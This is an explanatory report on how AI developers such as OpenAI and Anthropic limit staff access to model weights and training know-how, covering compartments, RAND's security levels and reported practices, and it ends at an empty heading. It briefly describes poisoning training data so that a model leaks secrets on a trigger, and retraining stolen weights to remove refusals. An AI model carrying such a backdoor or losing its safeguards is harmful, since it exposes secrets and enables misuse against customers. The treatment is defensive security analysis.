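# Restricting access to AI development secrets to a small group of trained staff

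## What AI developers keep secret, and why their customers care

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the large AI models that other businesses rent or build into their own products. Making such a model takes a great deal of computing power and data, as well as know-how about training that each company has built up at high cost and mostly does not publish. Developers worry about losing both this know-how and the models themselves. One defence is to limit access to the most sensitive material to a restricted group of named employees. The usual rule for joining is need-to-know, meaning that people get the information only if their current work requires it.

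A developer restricts access to its secrets mainly to protect itself, but it can also present the restriction to customers as a sign of good security. Suppose a hospital wants an AI model to draft letters and sends security questions to each vendor. One vendor might answer that only a small group of trained and approved employees can see the information it uses to build its models. That may well be true, but the hospital cannot tell from the answer which information the vendor means or what sort of thief the restriction would stop.

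### What there is to steal

The most obvious target is the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it behaves. The developer stores them in a very large file, and anyone who copies the file and has the right computers can run the model.

The know-how is harder to define. An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design knowledge that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, sorts insights by the stage at which developers use them. Some apply to the main training run, such as a network design or a way of cleaning data at scale. Others apply afterwards, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Methods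 for running a finished model more cheaply also count.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include methods for choosing and cleaning data in their definition, but not raw datasets. A company still has reason to guard its datasets, since it may have paid for them or spent months assembling them. It also guards the training recipe (which data, in what order, with which settings) and the code that implements it, which can run to tens of thousands of lines. A vendor could limit access to its recipes to thirty people while letting a thousand see the datasets, and the hospital would not learn that from the vendor's answer.

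Plans and test results can be more sensitive than they look. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI systems, examine how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish lists benchmark scores for unreleased models among the sensitive data. A rival who sees a good score learns that some approach has worked, which can be useful even without further details.

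Each company decides for itself what to keep secret, and those decisions change over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the curve of the company's pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model has learned to predict text before any later training. OpenAI's chief scientist had released his company's curve a month earlier. "Labs rarely share this kind of data," Kaplan wrote.

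### Why a file is easier to guard than an idea

A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. A thief has to move all of that off the company's network, and a security team can watch for a transfer of that size. The developer also decides where the weights are stored. RAND's earlier work on weights set out five levels of protection, and even the second level includes keeping them on servers and never on laptops. Some companies go further. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters of computers to make the weights harder to steal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

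The same insight, such as a training recipe, may exist in code, in an internal document and in its inventors' memories. Locking the code repository does not stop the inventors from sharing it. An employee can pass on some insights in a brief conversation, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, or reveal them by leaving a screen in view.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Experts at their workshop said that some of the most important ideas could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The study's example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Many techniques help the company only when engineers in several teams apply them, so more people may need to know the better ideas. Restricting staff access also can't protect some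 ideas once the product ships, because outsiders can partly work out a model's design from its outputs and response times.

Someone who steals a model's weights has a working model that day, while someone who steals an insight has a method that may improve every model they train from then on. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is an example from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. A thief who obtained it before its inventors described it publicly would have had no model to run, but with computers, data and skilled engineers, they could have made any language model of their own much more usable. A thief without those resources can still sell the method to someone who has them. A person who studies stolen weights can also recover some of the techniques behind them.

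### What the know-how is worth

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing power developers need each year to train a model to the same standard. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power needed for language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold reduction each year.

A newer estimate is that the compute needed to reach a fixed capability fell about sixfold each year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They modeled capability as *k* times the logarithm of training compute, plus a term *b* for the quality of the algorithms. To find *k*, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family the recipe stays the same and mainly the amount of compute changes, so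 the slope shows the effect of compute alone, which gave a *k* of about 0.168. Among leading models *b* rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell each year by a factor of *e* to the power 0.297/0.168, or roughly six.

The estimate ranges from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement, depending on which Llama family is used to set *k*. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, their central estimate was ninefold.

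*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives far higher estimates of 16 to 60 times a year. They concern the narrower question of how much less compute a later developer needs to match a level that someone else has already reached. A reader objected that the result comes largely from two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers used extra compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. That objection is fair if the aim is to measure the best methods at each date. The post's question matters more to a rival trying to catch up, but even there, two models that used so much compute make a shaky baseline.

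Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's summary, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, part of the evidence comes from Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. Kaplan's explanation is that reinforcement learning after the main training run can raise capability a good deal without changing the loss. That stage also uses computing power, so know-how does not account for the whole gain.

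Suppose a company two years behind the leader obtained all of the leader's methods at once. If better methods make training three times as efficient each year, the company could train an equally capable model with about a ninth of the compute it would otherwise need. If they make it six times as efficient, it would need about a thirty-sixth. A real theft would help much less, because nobody steals everything and the thief still has to make the methods work.

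Rivals also learn a lot without stealing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. That difference of about seven months includes what they gain from training on American models' outputs and reading researchers' blog posts, as well as from espionage and talk at San Francisco house parties. Restricting secrets to a small group can help prevent leaks through espionage and party talk, but it is unknown how many of the seven months those leaks account for.

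### Who might try to take it

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort attackers into five classes by what they can spend on one operation and match a security level to each.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
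| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders |
| 4 | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 experts, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

An insider is anyone with legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor, who could steal secrets or leak them, deliberately or by mistake. A disgruntled researcher has nothing like the million dollars a criminal syndicate might spend, but already has access, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that defending against either takes a comparable investment. An intelligence service can also bribe an employee or get its own candidate hired. A company that could stop a resentful researcher acting alone may not stop the same researcher with a state's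 money and advice.

Insiders leak secrets for different reasons. Malicious insiders do it deliberately, for money, out of anger, or because a rival or a government sent them. Coerced insiders do it unwillingly because someone has a hold over them, perhaps a threat to publish something embarrassing. Careless insiders don't realise anything is wrong when they say too much in a conference talk or to a friend at another company, and they are easy to underrate. Experts in the RAND study named attacks through people as their highest priority, and thought that even the weakest class of attacker could exploit former employees or trick current ones. These findings are the judgements of twenty people who took part in or around one workshop in May 2025, rather than a count of thefts.

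### What it matters to a customer

When a rival takes a developer's training technique, the developer's customers suffer little direct harm. The rival might even sell them a cheaper model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave open whether the spread of general improvements does society more good or harm.

A developer's filters, misuse monitoring and ability to close accounts only work on its own servers. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it elsewhere without these safeguards, and can retrain it until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. They might then use it to write a convincing fraudulent email to the payroll office of a hospital that uses the same model to draft its letters.

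Tampering could do even more damage, because a model's customers all depend on the same weights, and someone who can change those weights or the data that shapes them can affect every customer at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe one such attack, in which someone poisons the training data so that the finished model leaks secrets when it encounters a trigger. Their framework covers tampering only where it bears on secrecy. Most computer systems separate permission to read a file from permission to change it, so a buyer who knows who can see a vendor's weights still has to ask who can change them.

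Customers also judge how a developer will treat their data by how it treats its own secrets. If all its staff can browse its most valuable files, it probably takes little care over other people's. This suspicion is reasonable but not conclusive, since separate teams and systems may handle the company's files and its customers' files. Strict protection of its own research is weaker evidence that a developer protects customer data. It loses money if its research leaks, but it has less reason to protect a hospital's letters, and that reason depends more on contracts and the law.

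### Development secrets and customers' data

Staff access to the developer's secrets is a separate question from staff access to customers' prompts and files, because different people need each. A researcher who designs training methods has no routine need to read a hospital customer's letters. A support engineer investigating a fault may need to read one, but doesn't need the training code.

The phrase "sensitive data" can mean a developer's secrets or its customers' data, so questions about the two are easily confused. The hospital may ask who can see the weights and training methods and be told that employees cannot read customers' conversations without permission, which is useful to know but doesn't answer the question. Or it may ask who can read its letters and be told about the small group of trained staff who work on the models. The vendor isn't necessarily lying in either case. The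 person filling in the questionnaire may have pasted the closest approved paragraph.

In a few cases, an AI vendor's secrets can include its customers' confidential information. If the vendor trains new models on customers' conversations, the staff who prepare the training data may be able to read those conversations. If a hospital pays the vendor to adjust a model using the hospital's own letters, the new weights may retain pieces of the letters, and anyone who can copy the weights may be able to extract them. A hospital in either position needs to know who can access the vendor's secrets as well as its own.

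## How a restricted group works, from informal rule to locked compartment

A vendor that limits its secrets to a small group may have a locked system and a list of names, or only an informal habit, such as not discussing the project at lunch. Either arrangement could fit the sentence on the hospital's questionnaire, but only the locked system would slow down a thief who had stolen an employee's password.

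### What counts as a restricted group

A restricted group starts with a defined asset, such as one training recipe and the code and documents that describe it. The company names the people who may see the asset and puts one person, the owner, in charge of adding and removing people. A technical barrier keeps everyone else out, and the system records who opened what and when.

The parts depend on one another. If nobody has defined the asset, employees have to guess whether a slide about the recipe falls under the rule. A list without an owner tends to grow, because every project has a reason to add people and nobody is responsible for removing them. Without a barrier, the list works only if people choose to follow it. Without a record, the company can't find out after a leak who had opened the file or how many copies exist.

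Most of this is ordinary computer security. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the American standards agency NIST, has separate entries on accounts, permissions and the movement of information. The entry on accounts, which STIGViewer reproduces, tells organisations to monitor and review accounts, and to notify account managers when someone leaves, transfers or no longer needs the information.

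Deciding what to protect is harder for know-how than for most company files. The recipe clearly belongs inside the boundary, but the owner also has to decide whether to include a chart of training costs or notes on a failed experiment. Experts in the RAND study of algorithmic insights stressed the value of knowing what does not work, so the failed experiment may deserve the same protection as a successful one.

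Companies often mention other safeguards alongside a restricted group, and each of them can exist without one:

- Vetting is a check on a person's background and reliability. A company could vet all its employees and then let every one of them read everything. It could also limit a recipe to ten people and vet none of them.
- Monitoring means recording and examining what people do on the company's systems. It may reveal that an employee copied the recipe last Tuesday, but it doesn't keep that employee out.
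- A confidentiality agreement is a legal promise not to disclose. Someone who has signed one can still open the file, and so can a thief using their account.
- Plain secrecy means that the company doesn't publish the information. A thousand employees may still be able to read it.

### Who can open the file

The simplest barrier is a role-based permission. An administrator creates a role, such as training engineer, and attaches permissions to it. Anyone who holds the role has those permissions until they leave it. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* applies this to AI development with a rule that only authorised users may start or change a training run.

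Roles are easy to manage but coarse. Every training engineer may be able to see every recipe, including recipes for models they have never worked on. Employees also collect roles as they move between projects, so an engineer who has worked on four projects may still be able to open the files of all four, and so may anyone who steals the engineer's password. *Zero Trust, Least Privilege, and Just-in-Time Access* (2025) attributes these standing permissions to the difficulty of updating someone's access automatically as their circumstances change. An access review, a periodic check that everyone holding a permission still needs it, catches some unneeded permissions, but they remain usable until the review takes place.

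Attribute-based permissions give finer control by checking every request against a rule about the person, the file and the situation. The rule might require the person to belong to the project, appear on the compartment's list and use a company laptop in an approved location. The system would then refuse a listed researcher who tried to open the recipe from a personal laptop in a hotel. Once the staff database shows that the researcher has moved to another project, the system also refuses their next request, without an administrator having to change their permissions. If nobody updates the database, the researcher keeps access.

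Either kind of permission can put need-to-know into practice. NIST's closely related principle of least privilege allows only the access "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks", according to STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*. The principle covers both people and software acting on their behalf, so it should also limit what an AI agent can read when it works under an engineer's account.

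Just-in-time access removes the standing permission altogether. Suppose an engineer has to repair a server that stores the recipe:

1. The engineer files a request that names the task, usually by pointing to a repair ticket.
2. The system or a human approver checks the request.
3. The system issues a credential that works only on that server and only for a short time, perhaps two hours.
4. When the time runs out, the system withdraws the permission and keeps a record of how the engineer used it.

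Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend this for administrators, who can often get around the limits that apply to researchers. They also recommend that administrators do routine work from ordinary accounts and switch to powerful ones only for specific tasks. Someone who steals an administrator's password between those tasks then gets very little, but could still wait for the next repair or file a plausible request of their own.

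In its guidance on least privilege, Google describes how staff can manage some live systems through tools that make predictable changes, so nobody needs to log in to the systems directly. An AI developer could use the same design to let engineers launch a training run without reading its recipe.

Under two-person authorisation, nobody can gain access without a second person's approval. The approval may be a step in software, which someone who controls the software could skip. A stronger version uses threshold cryptography. The company splits the key to a file into, say, three shares held by three people, and the file opens only when two of them combine their shares. A thief who takes over one person's account gets only one share, which is not enough to open the file.

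Two people can still conspire. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI companies against the most capable states, reprints NIST's advice to rotate the duty so that the same pair does not always approve each other's requests. NIST also warns organisations to consider emergencies, when waiting for a second person could endanger the public. Thiergart and colleagues consider two-person approval especially important for AI companies because private employers have limited means of vetting staff against a sophisticated adversary.

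Two-person authorisation protects model weights better than know-how. Stealing the weights requires access to the file, which the second person can refuse, but a researcher who has read the training recipe can describe it to others without anyone's approval.

### Where the information can go next

Permissions control who can open a file. NIST has a separate control, information flow enforcement, for where the information may go afterwards. A compartment covers both, because it is a defined body of information with its own list of authorised people and its own handling rules. Intelligence agencies and the military have long relied on compartments and need-to-know to reduce leaks (Fortune, 2026).

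A company has to decide where to draw the boundaries between compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that it could, for example, separate new network designs from methods of processing training data, current capabilities from future research plans, or general improvements from techniques specific to dangerous capabilities. The aim is to limit how much the company loses when one person or account is compromised (the "blast radius") and to reduce the number of people who know the whole method.

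*AI Integrity* (2026) gives a more detailed example from data filtering, which removes unwanted or malicious material before training. One team might detect spam while another looks for hidden messages, so that no insider understands the complete pipeline. A malicious insider trying to slip poisoned data through would then know how to get past only one filter. *AI Integrity* also acknowledges that compartments have downsides and calls the field of securing algorithmic secrets "significantly underdeveloped".

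Once the boundaries exist, each compartment gets a codeword unrelated to its contents, such as ALPINE. Access lists, agreements and internal messages all use the codeword, because a descriptive name like "efficient long-document attention" would give away the idea in every calendar invitation and support ticket. The company also has to guard the document that matches codewords to projects, since anyone who finds it can work out which teams are worth attacking.

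Members then sign an agreement specific to the compartment. Unlike the general confidentiality agreement that most employees sign, it cites the codeword, sets out the handling rules and forbids sharing the contents with people in other compartments. The agreement can't stop members from talking, but once they have signed it, they can't easily claim that they thought a colleague was allowed to know. The company can also remind them of it when they leave.

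People in different compartments still need information from each other. A sanitised summary lets one team answer another's question without handing over its method. Someone inside the compartment writes the summary, leaving out the techniques and settings, and the owner authorises its release. The writer has to know the method well enough to see what a clever reader could infer from the summary. Each summary still reveals something, so a person who collects twenty of them may learn more than any of the writers intended.

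The company logs these transfers and labels each one with its source and sensitivity. Monitoring software searches all the logs for unusual patterns. It should raise an alert if one person copies material from several compartments into a single folder, even if every transfer was approved. The operating system can also use labels on the files to block some transfers, such as saving a marked file to a private cloud account.

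In a stricter version, the kernel (the core of the operating system) passes the label on to any file that a program derives from the original. If a researcher copies two paragraphs of a restricted document into a new one, the new document is restricted too. But the kernel can't label the new file if someone reads the document and types its main idea into an unconnected machine.

Each compartment encrypts its files and backups with its own keys, preferably held in its own key-management system. An intruder with full control of one compartment's servers may manage to copy another compartment's files, but can't read them. Separate keys don't protect against an intruder who takes over a member's account, because the member's computer has to decrypt the files for the member to work on them.

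A company can also trace a leak by putting a unique mark in each recipient's copy of a document, or by giving different people slightly different versions of the same recipe and seeing which version appears outside. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the altered versions canary traps. The company must make sure that none of its own engineers trains a model from an altered copy.

### RAND's five levels

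Brass-Gershovich and colleagues arrange these mechanisms into five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, numbered to match their five classes of attacker. Each level includes everything from the levels below it. The table lists the main additions at each level.

| Level | Limits on who knows | Devices and buildings | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No compartments | Internal test models off the public internet; intrusion detection | Confidentiality agreements that cover insights |
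| ISL2 | Informal need-to-know; role-based permissions | Disk encryption; central management of phones and laptops | Security training; formal exit procedures; protection for whistleblowers |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with lists, codewords, agreements and transfer logs; attribute-based and just-in-time access | No personal devices or USB drives; divided networks; limits on screenshots | Screening of new hires; spot checks; software that flags unusual behaviour |
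| ISL4 | Separate keys; two people for the most sensitive insights; individually marked copies | Production systems cut off from the internet; no Wi-Fi; shielded and soundproof rooms | Travel approval; disclosure of risky relationships; searches on leaving; compulsory holidays |
| ISL5 | No one in two top compartments at once; transfers by hand | Buildings to the standard for the most sensitive US intelligence; separate suppliers for each compartment | Government clearance or an equivalent; no remote work; possibly housing on site |

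Compulsory holidays are on the list because someone who covers a dishonest employee's duties for two weeks may discover the dishonesty.

A restricted group in the full sense starts at ISL3. At ISL2, managers decide case by case who needs to see what, and the company may have no formal list. The study's summary table for ISL2 includes authorisation lists, but its detailed description of the level does not. The detailed description is the better guide because the study's worked example also follows it.

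Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many AI developers may already have the measures in ISL1 and ISL2, which are mostly good general practice. ISL3 is a noticeable burden, but similar to what security-conscious defence contractors already accept. ISL4 and ISL5 would change a research company's daily work, and some of their measures might need government help and years of preparation.

A company can aim for different security levels for different assets. It might protect its weights to level 4 of RAND's separate scale for weights and its insights only to ISL2, if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights. So if a vendor quotes the hospital a high security level for its models, the hospital may still not know how well the vendor protects its recipes.

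The draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues is designed to stop the same attackers as ISL5, but adds five staff tiers, with deeper checks and closer monitoring at each higher tier. Rooms with access to protected information must always contain at least two people from the top tier, who escort everyone else. The systems that hold the weights run only tested and signed software, and researchers can't write code interactively on them. Researchers run their experiments on a wider network, which also has no outside connection.

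An employee's tier shows how far the company trusts them. A compartment's list is based on what each person's work requires, so even a top-tier employee may be left off the list for a particular recipe. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough at this level, or whether governments would have to take part.

### One researcher's request at each level

The RAND study illustrates its levels with an invented company, FrontierOrg, whose Training Process team has found a recipe that reaches a given level of capability with far less computing power than competitors need. Dr. Chen's team, Data Curation, is deciding what data to work on next, and she needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data.

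Without compartments, she asks a colleague on Slack. He pastes the complete recipe and the analysis behind it into a channel that dozens of employees can read, and she downloads a copy to her laptop. An attacker who takes over her account, or any other account in the channel, now has a method worth hundreds of millions of dollars in computing costs. Nobody logs who read the recipe, so FrontierOrg can't work out afterwards how many copies there are.

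At ISL1, FrontierOrg now has proper logins, encrypted and recorded messages, monitoring, and confidentiality agreements, but no restricted group. Dr. Chen reads the recipe in the Training Process team's files, which any employee can open. The attacker with her account gets the recipe and can then read every other team's secrets.

At ISL2 she can no longer open those files from her account. She asks her manager, who asks the leader of the Training Process team. Her work doesn't require the recipe itself, so the leader sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. The attacker gets the summary and the Data Curation team's own material. This is the largest improvement in the example, and FrontierOrg achieves it with ordinary file permissions and managers who are willing to refuse requests.

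At ISL3 the two teams have become compartments, ALPINE for Training Process and SUMMIT for Data Curation. The ALPINE owner authorises a researcher to write a sanitised summary and send it through a logged channel. The monitoring system raises an alert because ALPINE has never sent anything to SUMMIT before. An attacker using Dr. Chen's account gets about as much information as at ISL2, but will find it harder to get more. If the attacker uses her name to request material from several other compartments, the pattern of requests may expose the theft. A bribed employee would face the same obstacle.

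At ISL4, two authorised ALPINE members must approve the request. Her copy of the summary carries a unique mark, and her computer applies the same export restrictions to anything she writes from it. The attacker again gets the summary and whatever SUMMIT files she can open. Even an attacker with full control of every SUMMIT server could not open ALPINE's files, which use different keys. Such an attacker could still learn how ALPINE's recipe behaves from the summary, which is on SUMMIT's servers, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that the attacker learns nothing about ALPINE.

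At ISL5, Dr. Chen does not know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who can see that it exists but have no access to the technical content. Two ALPINE researchers prepare the summary in their own secure building, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it to a handover point on a removable drive under a two-person rule. SUMMIT's network has no outside connection, so an attacker can no longer take over her account remotely and would have to get into the building or recruit someone who works there. An attacker who succeeded would have SUMMIT's secrets and the summary.

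From ISL2 upwards, a thief would gain about the same from taking over her account. The higher levels make the account harder to take over and harder to use to reach anything else. This matters a great deal against an intelligence service that can spend a year on the attack, but much less against a criminal who would have moved on to another company anyway.

The example covers only someone outside the compartment that holds the recipe. An attacker who takes over an ALPINE researcher's account at ISL2 or ISL3 can probably read the recipe, although the stricter device rules and behavioural monitoring at ISL3 may expose the theft. At ISL4 the attacker would also have to get past the two-person rule. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that at ISL5 even a recruited insider can reach only one compartment. If that compartment is ALPINE, the insider may already have memorised the recipe.

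### How much the levels rest on

The RAND researchers built the levels from expert judgement. They catalogued 44 routes an attacker could take to an algorithmic insight, 38 of them carried over from RAND's earlier work on weights. The six new ones cover watching or listening from outside a building, hidden devices inside it, people reading over a shoulder, former employees, drawing information out of someone in conversation, and poisoning training data. File permissions can't stop a camera from recording a whiteboard, so the levels include window coverings and soundproof rooms as well as access lists.

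Of the twenty experts, ten met for the two-day workshop in San Francisco and ten filled in worksheets on their own. They judged whether each type of attacker could use each route and whether defences could stop it. The researchers turned the answers into scores, compared the apparent strength of attackers and defences, and adjusted the levels where the defences looked too weak or too strong. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each, and later asked participants and attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to comment on a draft.

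This is a reasonable way to draw up a first list of precautions, and asking people from different fields probably caught routes that computer security specialists alone would have missed. But no company tried the levels and counted its leaks before and after, so the claim that ISL3 can probably stop a criminal group is an informed opinion. Outsiders also can't examine the scores in detail, because the appendix cited for the full results contains the Dr. Chen example but no scores.

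Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn against using the levels as a compliance checklist. They call the framework conditional because it describes what a company would probably need to protect a given insight from a given attacker, while the company decides whether the insight is worth the effort.

The experts largely agreed about the lower levels, and they agreed that protecting insights requires sophisticated compartments, but they disagreed about physical security. Some with a background in conventional computer security doubted that soundproofing and shielded buildings were necessary or worth the money. Most from the intelligence world thought them essential for defending against a state.

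There is good evidence that people can steal sensitive information just by looking. The study cites experiments from 2016 in which hired testers tried to read such information off screens and desks at 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and about half the attempts took less than 15 minutes. These results support using privacy screens and keeping desks clear, which are cheap measures. They provide little evidence about shielding a building against radio signals, which defends against much rarer and better-equipped attackers. Much of the disagreement among experts may arise because they had different attackers in mind.

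The experts also disagreed about whether security measures were worth adopting if they would slow down research or change a company's culture. Few on either side denied that the threat was real or that strong security would have serious drawbacks. Whether the protection is worthwhile depends on how valuable the insights are and who is likely to try to steal them. Only one of the twenty participants was there as an expert in AI research, the work that these measures would disrupt most.

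## What AI companies say they do, and what has been reported

Outsiders can't see an AI company's permission lists. To find out whether a restricted group exists, they have to rely on what the company promises, what it reports about its current controls, and what its staff tell journalists.

Each kind of evidence has its own weakness. A company writes its own commitments and can change them. When it reports that a control is running, it has some reason to be careful because the claim could turn out to be false, but it also chooses which controls to mention. Current and former staff know how people actually work, but reporters often can't name them, and these sources may be unhappy with the company or may be describing arrangements that it has since changed.

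OpenAI may have locked down its most important project while most of its engineers could still search the code for everything else.

### Tenting at OpenAI

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing several unnamed people close to OpenAI, that the company had tightened control of its secrets. Under the new system, reportedly called tenting, only people whom the company had "read into" a project could see information about it, according to SiliconANGLE's summary of the story, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). The example given was o1, a model that OpenAI developed in 2024 and trained to reason at length before it answers.

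The tent around o1 covered conversation as well as code and data. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that staff on the project, codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who had also been admitted. A list of members, a codeword and a rule about who can discuss the project are all features of a formal compartment, which RAND's scale requires from ISL3 upwards. Neither account mentions the other features, such as a named owner, a signed agreement for each project or a log of what leaves the tent, so it is hard to tell how close OpenAI came to that level.

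The restriction annoyed people. Cross-team work became harder and development slowed. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the newspaper. This is to be expected when a project has a single access boundary, because an engineer who needs one fact about the model has to be let in on the whole project or go without.

The same person described a later change, in which OpenAI gave more people access to the parts they needed and kept them out of the rest. This loosened the restrictions for engineers who had been excluded, but it also divided the secret more finely. More people know something about the project, so any one fact has more ways to leak, while a thief who takes over one account gets a smaller share of the whole. That is probably a good trade for a training recipe whose value lies in the combination of many choices, but a worse one for a single idea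 that somebody could pass on in a sentence.

SiliconANGLE connects the tightening with DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its R1 model in January 2025 and that OpenAI suspected of training on ChatGPT's answers. Tenting would not have prevented this, because anyone with an account can collect a model's answers. OpenAI told the Financial Times that the changes were part of a broader investment in security and not a response to any one incident. The dates give this some support, since OpenAI tented o1 in 2024 and hired its security chief, Dane Stuckey, that October, before R1's release. OpenAI's comment also in effect confirms that it had made changes, the details of which come from anonymous sources.

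The reports also described fingerprint scans at sensitive laboratories, systems kept offline, and a rule that internal systems could not connect to the internet without explicit approval. These measures would slow down an intruder or an employee trying to send files out, but they don't determine who inside the company may read what.

### The shared code repository

Sixteen months later, in November 2026, Reuters reported a different picture in an investigation that NDTV also carried. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company stored most of its code in a single repository, a common arrangement in the software industry because engineers can reuse one another's work and change connected programs together. Anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many of its projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own jobs.

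This is roughly how RAND's fictional FrontierOrg works at ISL1, where Dr. Chen can open another team's files without asking anyone. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a site for storing code, and on Slack. The five people thought that a motivated thief could still find important information there, although one of them agreed with OpenAI that the company had since restricted access to sensitive work.

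The repository's size and complexity may once have put off some thieves, but they no longer protect it because an AI agent can search all of it. A file that reveals little by itself becomes more sensitive when a thief can easily read it alongside a hundred thousand others. In July 2026, three outside security researchers reached the repository through employees' accounts.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It added that the shared repository does not contain all of its code, or include the model weights or other critical details of its models.

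Both accounts could be true. OpenAI could have put the o1 training recipe in a locked repository and left the software for running experiments, loading data and testing models in the shared one. A rival could learn a good deal from that software without seeing the recipe. The five people and the company may also disagree about what counts as sensitive, and OpenAI's phrase "critical details" lets the company decide which details to include. "Much of" is also a weaker claim than "all of". Neither side has published a list of which projects were in which repository, so there is no way to tell how much was exposed.

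The five people described past practice, in some cases dating from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Employees had taken their worries to senior leaders and the board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's reply describes its current practice, so it doesn't show when any fix was made.

Some evidence suggests that much of the security work is recent. According to one person, the executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure in August 2026. Three people said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers test new models. OpenAI said it now does. After Reuters asked for comment, the company announced that it was planning its "next internal security sprint". The Reuters article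 appeared a few weeks after prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

Moving a quarter of a department is expensive, so a company would be unlikely to do it for show. But the move is a measure of effort, not of how many people can open the shared repository today or what is left in it.

### Anthropic's second person

Anthropic has published much more than OpenAI's critics could get out of OpenAI, and nearly all of it concerns weights. In *Frontier Model Security* (July 2023), Anthropic argued that AI developers should combine just-in-time access with two-party control, its name for two-person authorisation, for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying advanced models. It claimed that even small laboratories could manage this, and said it was still implementing the idea itself.

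In October 2024 the company set out a fuller plan, which is still on its policy page and labeled non-binding (Anthropic, 2026). To access the weights, an employee would need a hardware security key, a justification and a colleague's approval. Access would be temporary and include only the permissions the job required. Researchers would have tools for working without direct access to the weights, and security staff would plant fake weights to catch intruders.

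The plan also called for protecting know-how. Several levels of clearance and separate permissions for each role would control access to "training techniques and hyperparameters". Hyperparameters are settings such as how quickly a model adjusts during training. Compartments would limit the damage from any one compromise. Of everything Anthropic has published, this comes closest to describing a restricted group for algorithmic insights. The company presented it as an intention, though it said that many of the measures on the whole list were already in place, without identifying them.

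In May 2025, Anthropic said the controls were now in place when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the safeguards were meant to make models harder to misuse and to protect their weights from theft. The company was not sure that the model needed them and adopted them as a precaution. It reported using more than 100 security controls, including two-person authorisation for access to weights.

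It also reported limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Weight files are large, so the limit makes them slow to steal. If it were 10 megabits a second, for instance, copying two terabytes would take about eighteen and a half days, which would give security staff that long to notice. The same limit would do little to protect a fifty-page training recipe, which could be copied in under a second.

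In 2023 Anthropic recommended requiring a second person's approval for access to all the systems used to build a model, but the control it reported running in 2025 covered only the weights. By its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had extended the rule to "model weights and other sensitive resources", which may or may not include training recipes. Most of the ten controls in that report, such as approved devices, hardware keys and hourly logins for powerful accounts, make a stolen password less useful. Only a few would hinder an employee who already has permission, chiefly the second person's approval, the limit on outgoing data, the ban on saving weights elsewhere and the monitoring.

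### Who counts as a sophisticated insider

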